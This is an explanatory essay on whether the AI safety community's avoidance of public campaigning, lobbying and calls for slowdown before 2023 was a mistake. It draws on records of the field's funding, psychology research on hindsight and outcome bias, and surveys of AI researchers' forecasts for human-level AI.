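# Was the AI safety community's political restraint before 2023 a mistake, judged by what was known then?

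## What did the AI safety community do and not do in politics before 2023?

The AI safety community before 2023 was a small set of researchers, funders and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members feared that AI might outperform people at most intellectual work before anyone knew how to make it reliably do what its builders intended. They also feared deliberate misuse, and races in which companies or states would cut corners on safety. They wrote technical papers, met AI developers privately and advised officials. They did almost no public campaigning or lobbying for particular laws, and they rarely called for slower AI development. Many people now call this a mistake, but whether it was one depends on what the community could reasonably have believed at the time.

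The community's oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, was founded in 2000. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, followed in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a dataset of organisations in the field. Some safety researchers worked inside AI companies, chiefly DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. The largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the foundation's first work on AI safety to 2015. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose early report *Potential risks from advanced artificial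 intelligence* was cautious, saying that the coming decades might bring substantial progress, possibly to the point where machines outperform people.

### The size of the field

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. Spending across the field was about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI, then the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers and OpenAI perhaps one, though the figures for both companies are anecdotal.

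The best available estimate for 2019 is about $40 million a year and 430 people working on AI, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation within effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and working time. It calls its figures extremely rough, and they cover only that movement. The 430 is not a staff count, but a survey percentage multiplied by a guess at the number of highly engaged members. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, 300 of them in technical research, and the full-time number in 2019 was probably well below that. The growth in money still matters here, because we can learn little from a field's decision not to campaign when it has $3 million a year, and rather more when it has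 $40 million.

### AGI, timelines, median and early tail

The community worried most about what is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do. Surveys of AI researchers tend to use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for human-level AI, and each survey defines it differently.

A person's *timelines* are her beliefs about when AGI or HLMI will arrive. They are best stated as probabilities by year, because a single date leaves out most of what she believes. The *median* is the year by which she gives arrival a 50% chance, and the *early tail* is the probability she places on much earlier dates. Suppose someone in 2016 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 85% by 2100. Her median of 2060 sounds remote, but she also believes there is a 10% chance of AGI within fourteen years.

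Forecasts of both the median and the early tail circulated at the time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) cited a survey on the median, in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that AI would outperform people at every task surveyed within fifty years. Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate concerned the early tail. As Berger and Oehlsen recall it, the estimate was at least a 10% chance by 2036 of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which need not be AGI. A person could hold both views and feel quite different degrees of urgency depending on which she had in mind.

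### Four activities under one word

Political restraint was the choice not to campaign publicly, lobby for specific laws or call for slower AI development. It did not rule out quiet policy research, which includes placing experts in or near government. Critics who say the community "ignored politics" treat these four activities as one, though they have different histories.

**Public campaigning.** The community addressed the public early and with some success. From 2 to 5 January 2015, AI researchers and company founders met economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan. The organisers admitted no press and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter followed within a week. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January and listed coverage by the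 BBC, CNBC and a dozen other outlets.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" and contained no requests to governments. DeepMind's three founders could sign such a letter, as could Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 11,000 people eventually signed it.

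It led to no sustained campaign. Two years later AI Impacts found little work devoted to outreach, largely because the organisations were "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly, and suggested that someone might usefully fill the gap over the next year or two. So at least one person in the field was questioning this part of the restraint by 2017. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates PauseAI and ControlAI, which both exist to campaign, to 2023. It also classes two organisations founded in 2014, including the Future of Life Institute, as advocacy groups, but those labels date from 2025 and may describe what the organisations have since become.

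**Lobbying for specific laws.** There is less public evidence of this. The Puerto Rico conference held a session on legislation on its last morning, with Google's general counsel on the panel. The session covered liability for self-driving cars, criminal uses of AI, and the legal framework for military and financial systems, but not AGI.

The second conference took place at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Participants agreed on 23 principles, which the institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). One calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Another would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures", but doesn't specify who should impose them or under what law.

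Brundage and colleagues came closer to asking governments for a specific measure. The 26 authors worked at FHI, CSER, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, and their February 2018 report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. They first recommended that policymakers collaborate closely with technical researchers on malicious uses of AI. Their other three recommendations concerned researchers' own responsibility, borrowing good practice from fields such as computer security, and involving a wider range of people. They left legislation for further study, including whether the legal definition of hacking should cover attacks that corrupt an AI system's training data, and when it might be feasible to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They set aside races between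 developers, which they called real and urgent, and mentioned human-level AI only in passing. Their report was the community's most policy-minded public document of these years, but it had little to do with the risk that motivated most of the community's members.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in 2020 that it had no concrete list of the intermediate goals it wanted to see achieved, because its expectations about their long-run effects were still shifting (*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*). Without such a list, there was little to lobby for. Some lobbying may have gone unrecorded, though, because conversations with legislators leave few public traces.

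**Calling for slower development.** None of these documents calls for a slowdown. The 2015 signatories assumed that work on making AI more capable would continue, and asked for research on its benefits as well. The Asilomar participants agreed that developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but that principle doesn't address how fast development should go. In 2020 Muehlhauser treated it as an open question whether speeding up AI development across the board would make a good outcome more or less likely. Individuals may well have argued for a slowdown in private or on blogs, but no leading organisation in the field appears to have publicly demanded one before 2023.

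**Quiet policy work.** The community was active in this area and increasingly well funded. 80,000 Hours (2018) named AI policy one of its priority career paths, alongside technical safety research, in December 2018. A month later Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes CSET's work as nonpartisan analysis and advice. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. CSET planned to give policymakers briefings "with practical policy options" and to train people for key policy roles.

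Spread evenly, the grant came to $11 million a year. That is more than the entire field had spent in 2016, and over a quarter of the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2019. Funding a think tank on this scale shows that Open Philanthropy cared about government, but it was also wary of prompting regulation too early. Its public case for the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists the risk that CSET might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Open Philanthropy thought CSET shared its caution and could be trusted to communicate carefully, so restraint was a deliberate part of the policy work in this case.

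CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, according to Open Philanthropy, and $38.9 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, bringing the total above $100 million. By July 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy also gave the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots in Oxford, $2.5 million over two years to do research and bring in new people, on top of support in May 2020. Muehlhauser's list of useful work included a seminar series on AI at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, for congressional and executive staff and some members of Congress.

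Muehlhauser's choice of precedent shows what the funders hoped such work might lead to. In 1991 two foundations paid for a study of what could happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The researchers presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped to draft the bill that the two introduced later that year. The resulting programme dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the example only to show that governance of a technology can have very large effects, not to claim that AI risk resembled loose warheads. The example involved no public campaign, but experts did help to draft a bill that became law, so the line between quiet advice and lobbying is less sharp than the labels suggest. The AI work differed, up to 2020 at least, in that there was no bill.

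### Spring 2023 and the two periods before it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the cautious letter of 2015, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic soon said publicly that the risk of catastrophe from AI deserved the same priority as nuclear war. Campaign groups formed, and the British and American governments set up institutes to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

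A demand that no leading organisation had made in the previous eight years had drawn worldwide attention within days. People could reasonably ask whether the community could have made it sooner, and whether it had wasted years in which AI companies grew richer and harder to regulate. But anyone who asks this in or after 2023 knows about ChatGPT, and so risks hindsight bias (overrating how predictable an event was) and outcome bias (judging a decision by its result).

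The evidence for 2014 to 2019 and for 2020 to 2022 also has to be judged separately, because restraint that was reasonable in 2016 could have become an error by 2021. In 2014 the field had two organisations and under two million dollars. CSET opened only in 2019, when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs. Between 2020 and 2022 the much larger GPT-3 was in use, CSET and GovAI were both working on policy, and, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the number of technical safety organisations and their staff began to climb quickly.

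## How do hindsight and outcome bias distort verdicts, and how can they be corrected?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it. They distinguish hindsight bias, which distorts judgments of how likely an event was, from outcome bias, which distorts judgments of how good a decision was. A result can be evidence of what information the decision-maker had at the time, so judging a decision by its result is outcome bias only when people give the result more weight than that evidence justifies.

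Suppose a couple choose a garden for their wedding when the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain and a hall would cost $2,000 more. It rains. One guest now remembers the forecast as 40% and says anyone could have seen the rain coming. This is hindsight bias, but she shows no outcome bias, because she still thinks the couple were right given the cost of the hall. Another guest remembers the 10% correctly, so he shows no hindsight bias. But he calls the plan foolish because it rained, when he would have praised it on a sunny day, and this is outcome bias.

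### Fischhoff's experiments on foresight

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that began research on hindsight bias. Students at Israeli universities read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told which outcome had occurred. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

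Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The probability of a Gurkha victory likewise rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than those who did not know the ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

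Knowing the ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Someone who knows about ChatGPT will likewise find it easy to pick out the earlier papers that pointed towards it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere.

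Raising the estimate is not always a mistake, because how a war ended is evidence about the war. The results of Fischhoff's next two experiments are harder to excuse this way. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and knowing it still raised their estimates of that outcome by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of fellow students who did not know the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A critic who asks what AI researchers should have expected in 2016 faces a task much like the second one.

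People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. Someone's account in 2023 of what she expected in 2016 is therefore weak evidence of what she expected then, whether she claims to have foreseen what happened or says that nobody could have.

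### How large is hindsight bias?

Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, gives the size of that effect as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), a preregistered replication of the same experiment, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave only d = 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to Seda and colleagues' study that the two may be the same.

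Two older meta-analyses found hindsight effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, or a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations (d). Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, reviewed 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

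So the bias is probably real, but it is modest on average and varies with the task. Its existence doesn't prove any particular critic wrong. It matters most when a verdict depends on small differences in probability. Much of the argument about restraint depends on such differences, because a 20% chance of AGI within twenty years might justify quite different plans than a 10% chance.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments on decisions

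In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether results affect how people judge a decision even when they know the exact odds. They gave 20 undergraduates a set of medical cases. In one, a man of 55 had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

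Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, although they had let it count, and one was unsure.

A third experiment used gambles, so that students had no reason to suspect the decision-maker knew something extra. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he turned it down. They rated his choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid. Political restraint was also a choice not to do something, and people tend to judge it by what they imagine a campaign would have achieved. Unlike the students, who were told how the rejected gamble would have turned out, they can't know what a campaign in 2016 would have done.

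In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was betting on their behalf that a card would be red. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck or from one with an unknown mix of red and black. In one version she tried the unknown deck, lost, and sensibly switched to the ordinary one, where she lost again. In another she tried the unknown deck and won, which was a reason to stay with it, but she switched anyway and won again. Although she reasoned better in the version where she lost, 12 students became less willing to let her decide for them after the losses, and only 3 became more willing. After the wins, 13 became more willing and 1 less.

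*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered replication of the heart operation scenario with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a very large effect (d = 1.10). The effect was smaller when the patient himself made the decision (d = 0.77). Outcome bias therefore seems more robust than hindsight bias, though this is only one scenario. The study also had no group that judged the decision without seeing an ending, so we can't tell whether a good outcome raises ratings more than a bad one lowers them.

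Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher when the patient lived. Some of what psychologists call bias may therefore be a disagreement about what makes a decision good. Anyone who thinks a bad outcome is enough to make a decision bad can call restraint a mistake without asking what people knew at the time. But that standard can't guide someone who still has to decide, because they don't yet know the outcome.

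### The Duluth drawbridge

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a case closer to the AI one, in which someone declines to pay for a precaution and the harm then occurs. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator through the winter, when no ships passed. If ice or a loose boat jammed under the bridge, the river could flood unless an operator raised the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

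The evidence was mixed. The river had never risen as high as the bridge in sixty years of records. An engineer warned about jams, but his superior called him overzealous. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in forty years but could not say when.

One group, acting as a planning committee, heard all this and decided whether to hire the operator. 24% said yes. A second group, acting as a jury, heard the same evidence after learning that the city had hired no one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to go by what the city could have known at the time, and 58% found the city liable. A mock-jury study by Hastie and colleagues, described in The Jury Expert, found a similar gap. People who did not know an accident had happened put its probability at 34% on average, and people who did know put it at 59%.

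The sample was small, and a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the planners were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. The experiment shows that people judge the same evidence differently before and after a flood, but it can't show which group judged it correctly. An AI forecast made in 2016 was likewise free of hindsight but could still have been complacent.

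### What reduces the biases

Warnings about hindsight bias seem to do little. In the studies that Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed, people did no better when researchers told them about the bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded unbiased answers. Considering alternative outcomes does help, but in the successful experiments participants had to give reasons why things might have gone differently or list facts that supported each possible outcome. Even then, the bias was only reduced, not eliminated.

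Asking people to imagine alternatives may not be enough to correct hindsight bias. In Kamin and Rachlinski's third group, the judge reminded participants that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. In this group, 56% found the city liable, nearly the same share as without the reminder. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors, so the question remains open. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a verdict.

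Working from records made at the time corrects part of the problem. A survey from 2016 still contains the probabilities people gave then, whereas their memories may have drifted, like those of the people who forecast Nixon's trips. But hindsight can still affect how people interpret a record. Fischhoff's students had the whole 150-word record in front of them, and knowing the ending still changed their reading of it. Hindsight can also affect which records a critic chooses, since a critic can always find one blog post that turned out to be right. A fairer method is to start with the surveys and documents that people in the field were likely to read, whatever those sources predicted, and then assess separately how strong the dissenters' case was.

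The only complete remedy is to judge without knowing the outcome. Two legal scholars, Wexler and Schopp, proposed splitting trials so that jurors would judge a defendant's conduct before hearing what harm followed, but nobody can now judge the AI safety community's restraint this way.

### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

A critic can reply that outcomes can be evidence about the decisions that preceded them. When a bridge collapses, we rightly investigate the engineers. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome may bear both on how probable an event was beforehand and on how well someone made a decision. It criticises American courts for having no systematic approach to such evidence.

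Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are informative when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Suppose one surgeon in ten is careless, and careless surgeons lose 20% of their patients while careful ones lose 5%. If we know only that a patient died, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 10% to about 31%. If we also know everything the surgeon knew and did, and can see that she was careful, the death shouldn't change our judgment of her.

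How strong the reply is therefore depends on how much of the decision we can see. The AI safety community published much of its reasoning, including forecasts and the case for some of its grants. We can judge those arguments directly, and later events add little. Later events are more useful as evidence about what was kept private or never written down. Staff at OpenAI or DeepMind may have seen unpublished results that made fast progress look likely, and the speed of progress after 2019 is some evidence that they had. It is also some evidence about how good the unwritten judgements were.

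Outcomes can also teach us about probabilities, especially when they repeat. If forecasters had given a 10% chance to each of twenty developments and twelve of them had happened, we could fairly conclude that the forecasters had read the evidence badly. One surprise is much weaker evidence. Learning from a surprise also doesn't protect anyone from hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people learned the true values of things they had earlier estimated. They then made better estimates of new objects, but also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. A critic can likewise have learned a lot about AI from ChatGPT and still be wrong about what the evidence showed in 2016.

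### Four questions for judging a past decision

An *ex ante judgement* is based only on the information and options available at the time of the decision. Four questions help keep a verdict on political restraint within those limits.

**What information was available at that date?** The answer should include misleading evidence, such as the sixty years of river levels in Duluth. It should also include what people could easily have found out, since not having looked is a poor excuse.

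A critic needs to name an alternative that was feasible, including who should have done what, with which money and staff, and what they should have asked for, and from whom. "Doing more in politics" is too vague to assess.

**Did it look better in expectation?** Under a rule of thumb in American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In Duluth, a 5% chance of a flood makes the expected damage $50,000 a year, which is too little to justify hiring the operator for $100,000. A 15% chance raises the expected damage to $150,000, which is enough. Both estimates were among the most common the students gave, so the verdict depended on a difference of ten percentage points, about the average shift in Fischhoff's first experiment.

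Political action on AI is harder to assess in this way. The potential harm is enormous, so even a small probability of it could justify a large expense. But while the operator was certain to prevent the flood, a campaign might achieve nothing or make matters worse. The calculation therefore has to multiply the expected harm by the share the campaign would probably avert, and add to the campaign's cost any damage it might do. People who agreed about when AGI would arrive could still disagree about these other numbers.

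One way to check a verdict for outcome bias is to ask whether it would stand if events had gone the other way. Suppose AI progress had stalled in 2019 and ChatGPT had never appeared. A critic of restraint who would then have praised the community for not raising a false alarm is relying on the outcome. Defenders of restraint should ask whether they would still defend it if an AI disaster had happened in 2021. Because vaguely imagining the alternative does little, both should write out how it might have happened and what evidence at the time supported it.

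Some errors pass this last test easily. As Baron and Hershey point out, the argument that someone should have gathered more information or considered other options is just as true when things turn out well, though we are more likely to notice it after a bad result. The couple with the garden wedding were careless if they never checked the forecast, even if the day was sunny, because checking takes a minute.

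The same goes for failing to prepare for a known possibility. Say the couple could have reserved a marquee for $100, and that without it rain would ruin $3,000 worth of food and furniture. A 10% chance of rain makes the expected loss $300, so they should have reserved the marquee, even if the day turned out sunny. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who similarly concluded from Pearl Harbor that, since no magic would provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

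Someone who in 2016 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years had reason to make preparations for that case that took little money or effort, whatever happened afterwards. A campaign that took much more would still have had to be justified by the same calculation as the bridge operator.

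## When did surveyed AI researchers of 2012 to 2019 expect human-level AI?

The AI safety community could consult surveys by five teams that asked AI researchers, between 2012 and 2019, how likely human-level AI was by year. Researchers typically put the date for a 50% chance between 2040 and 2070. The dates for a 10% chance were much earlier, and in the first survey that date was 2022. But the answers shifted by decades with the wording of the question, so neither kind of date deserves much confidence.

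### The five surveys

The earliest survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), collected answers from 170 people in four groups approached in 2012 and 2013. Of these, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a goal that few AI researchers pursued directly at the time. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. Among the 100 most cited authors in AI, 29 replied, and their median was 2050. There were enough conference-goers to bring the combined median down to 2040. The groups' median dates for a 10% chance differed much less, ranging from 2020 to 2024.

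Later surveys sampled more broadly. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Three years after that survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues emailed everyone who had published at the two conferences in 2018, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared the answers that experts in AI and robotics gave in early 2017 with those of 548 readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people in person at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018.

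| Survey | Fielded | Replies | What AI would have to do | Result, with years converted to dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
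| Walsh | Early 2017 | 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | AI experts: 10% by 2035, 50% by 2061, 90% by 2109. Robotics experts: 2033, 2065, 2118 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | July–August 2018 | 164 complete replies from 406 people (40%) | 90% or 99% of the tasks that people do for pay | 90% of tasks: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043. 99% of tasks: 10% by 2043, 50% by 2068 |
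| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly September–October 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%), of which 296 usable | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 50% by 2060 |

According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, Walsh's non-experts gave a median date of 2039 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, more than twenty years earlier than either expert group. Walsh concluded that technological barriers might give society more time to prepare than the public feared, and that public expectations might need to be "dampened". Anyone warning the public in 2017 that AGI might be near would have had to answer a professor of AI who had survey data to support the opposite view.

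The AI safety community produced much of this evidence, so it had good access to it. Bostrom ran FHI, where three of the five researchers on the 2016 survey had posts, and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped fund that survey. GovAI led the 2019 survey, with support from Open Philanthropy and CSET. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the 2019 forecasts records what researchers believed late that year, but it dates from June 2022, so few people making plans in late 2019 could have read it.

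Most people who received these invitations ignored them, which could have biased the results if those with strong views about AGI were more likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. Grace and colleagues handled this better by leaving the subject of the survey out of their invitation and comparing the people who replied with 399 who did not. Those who replied had fewer citations and had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for the others. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so this difference probably had little effect on the forecasts.

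### How much did AI have to be able to do?

Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could match a typical human in most professions. Grace and colleagues asked about AI that could match humans at every task, and do so more cheaply. They expected this stricter definition to produce later dates. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace wrote that earlier surveys had medians between 2035 and 2050, and that the later date in 2016 was surprising given how much machine learning had progressed in between. She thought the stricter definition explained part of the difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because Walsh used the easier definition a few months later and his AI experts still answered 2061.

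Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested how much the definition mattered by asking the same people about several levels of ability. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems would do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the earlier date was arguably more relevant, since an AI system could be dangerous long before it could do every job. The headline figure from 2016 was for the end of this process, so AI might have become dangerous before that date.

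### How wording and background moved the dates

Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents when to expect "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. But respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance only within 122 years.

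Before answering the second version, respondents had considered particular jobs such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Doing so may have reminded them of obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task". The answers for single jobs were also inconsistent with the general ones. AI Impacts gives a median of 50 years for an even chance of automating AI research, but 40 years for every task, which includes AI research.

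A subtler change in the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people held settled beliefs, both methods would produce the same curve. But the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, while the second group's median probability at 40 years was only 30%.

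Asking for years also produced earlier dates in the early tail. Respondents asked for years put a 10% chance of HLMI 15 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 1% chance within ten years and 10% within twenty. The two changes in wording together had a very large effect. When asked for the probability of full automation within twenty years, the median respondent answered 0.01%, a thousandth of the figure for HLMI. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence about which method was more accurate, so they averaged the two. Müller and Bostrom, and later Gruetzemacher and colleagues, asked only for years, the method that tends to produce earlier dates.

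Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. Both groups published at the same conferences, and many of those who had studied in Asia worked elsewhere. A 44-year gap between people with access to the same research suggests that their answers reflected general outlook at least as much as technical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2019, but it was not robust after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

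The best-known estimate for an early arrival of HLMI, a 10% chance within nine years of 2016, depends on how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Suppose nine researchers give HLMI a 1% chance within a decade and a tenth gives it 90%. The average is about 10%, although nine of the ten think it very unlikely. Something like this seems to have happened in 2016, since the median respondent put the 10% chance at least 15 years away. Averaging is a reasonable way to form a forecast if we can't tell which researchers are right, because it gives the minority some weight, but it would be wrong to quote the result as a typical researcher's view.

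A third of those Grace and colleagues asked had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive. More than half guessed that their views did not differ much from the typical AI researcher's, although their forecasts were decades apart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents a chart on which the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled every three and a half months for six years. The combined forecast gave this trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years. Probably few respondents worked out that this would multiply the computing power by about 20 billion.

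### What the respondents thought about risk

Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good" and 25% for "good", but 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted it to give less.

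The respondents' other answers showed less urgency. They assessed an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the problem it raised was at least moderately important, but only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field, and 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems. Among 74 people who described the misunderstandings behind public fears of AI, 13 said the public underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, while two said the public overestimated it.

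Estimates of the risk varied between surveys, partly because the teams summarised them differently. Müller and Bostrom reported a mean of 18% for an existential catastrophe among all respondents, and 8% among the most cited authors. Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome in 2019, but the mean of the same answers was 7%. A few very high answers raise a mean but barely change a median, so Müller and Bostrom's 18% is not directly comparable with the 5% from the 2016 survey.

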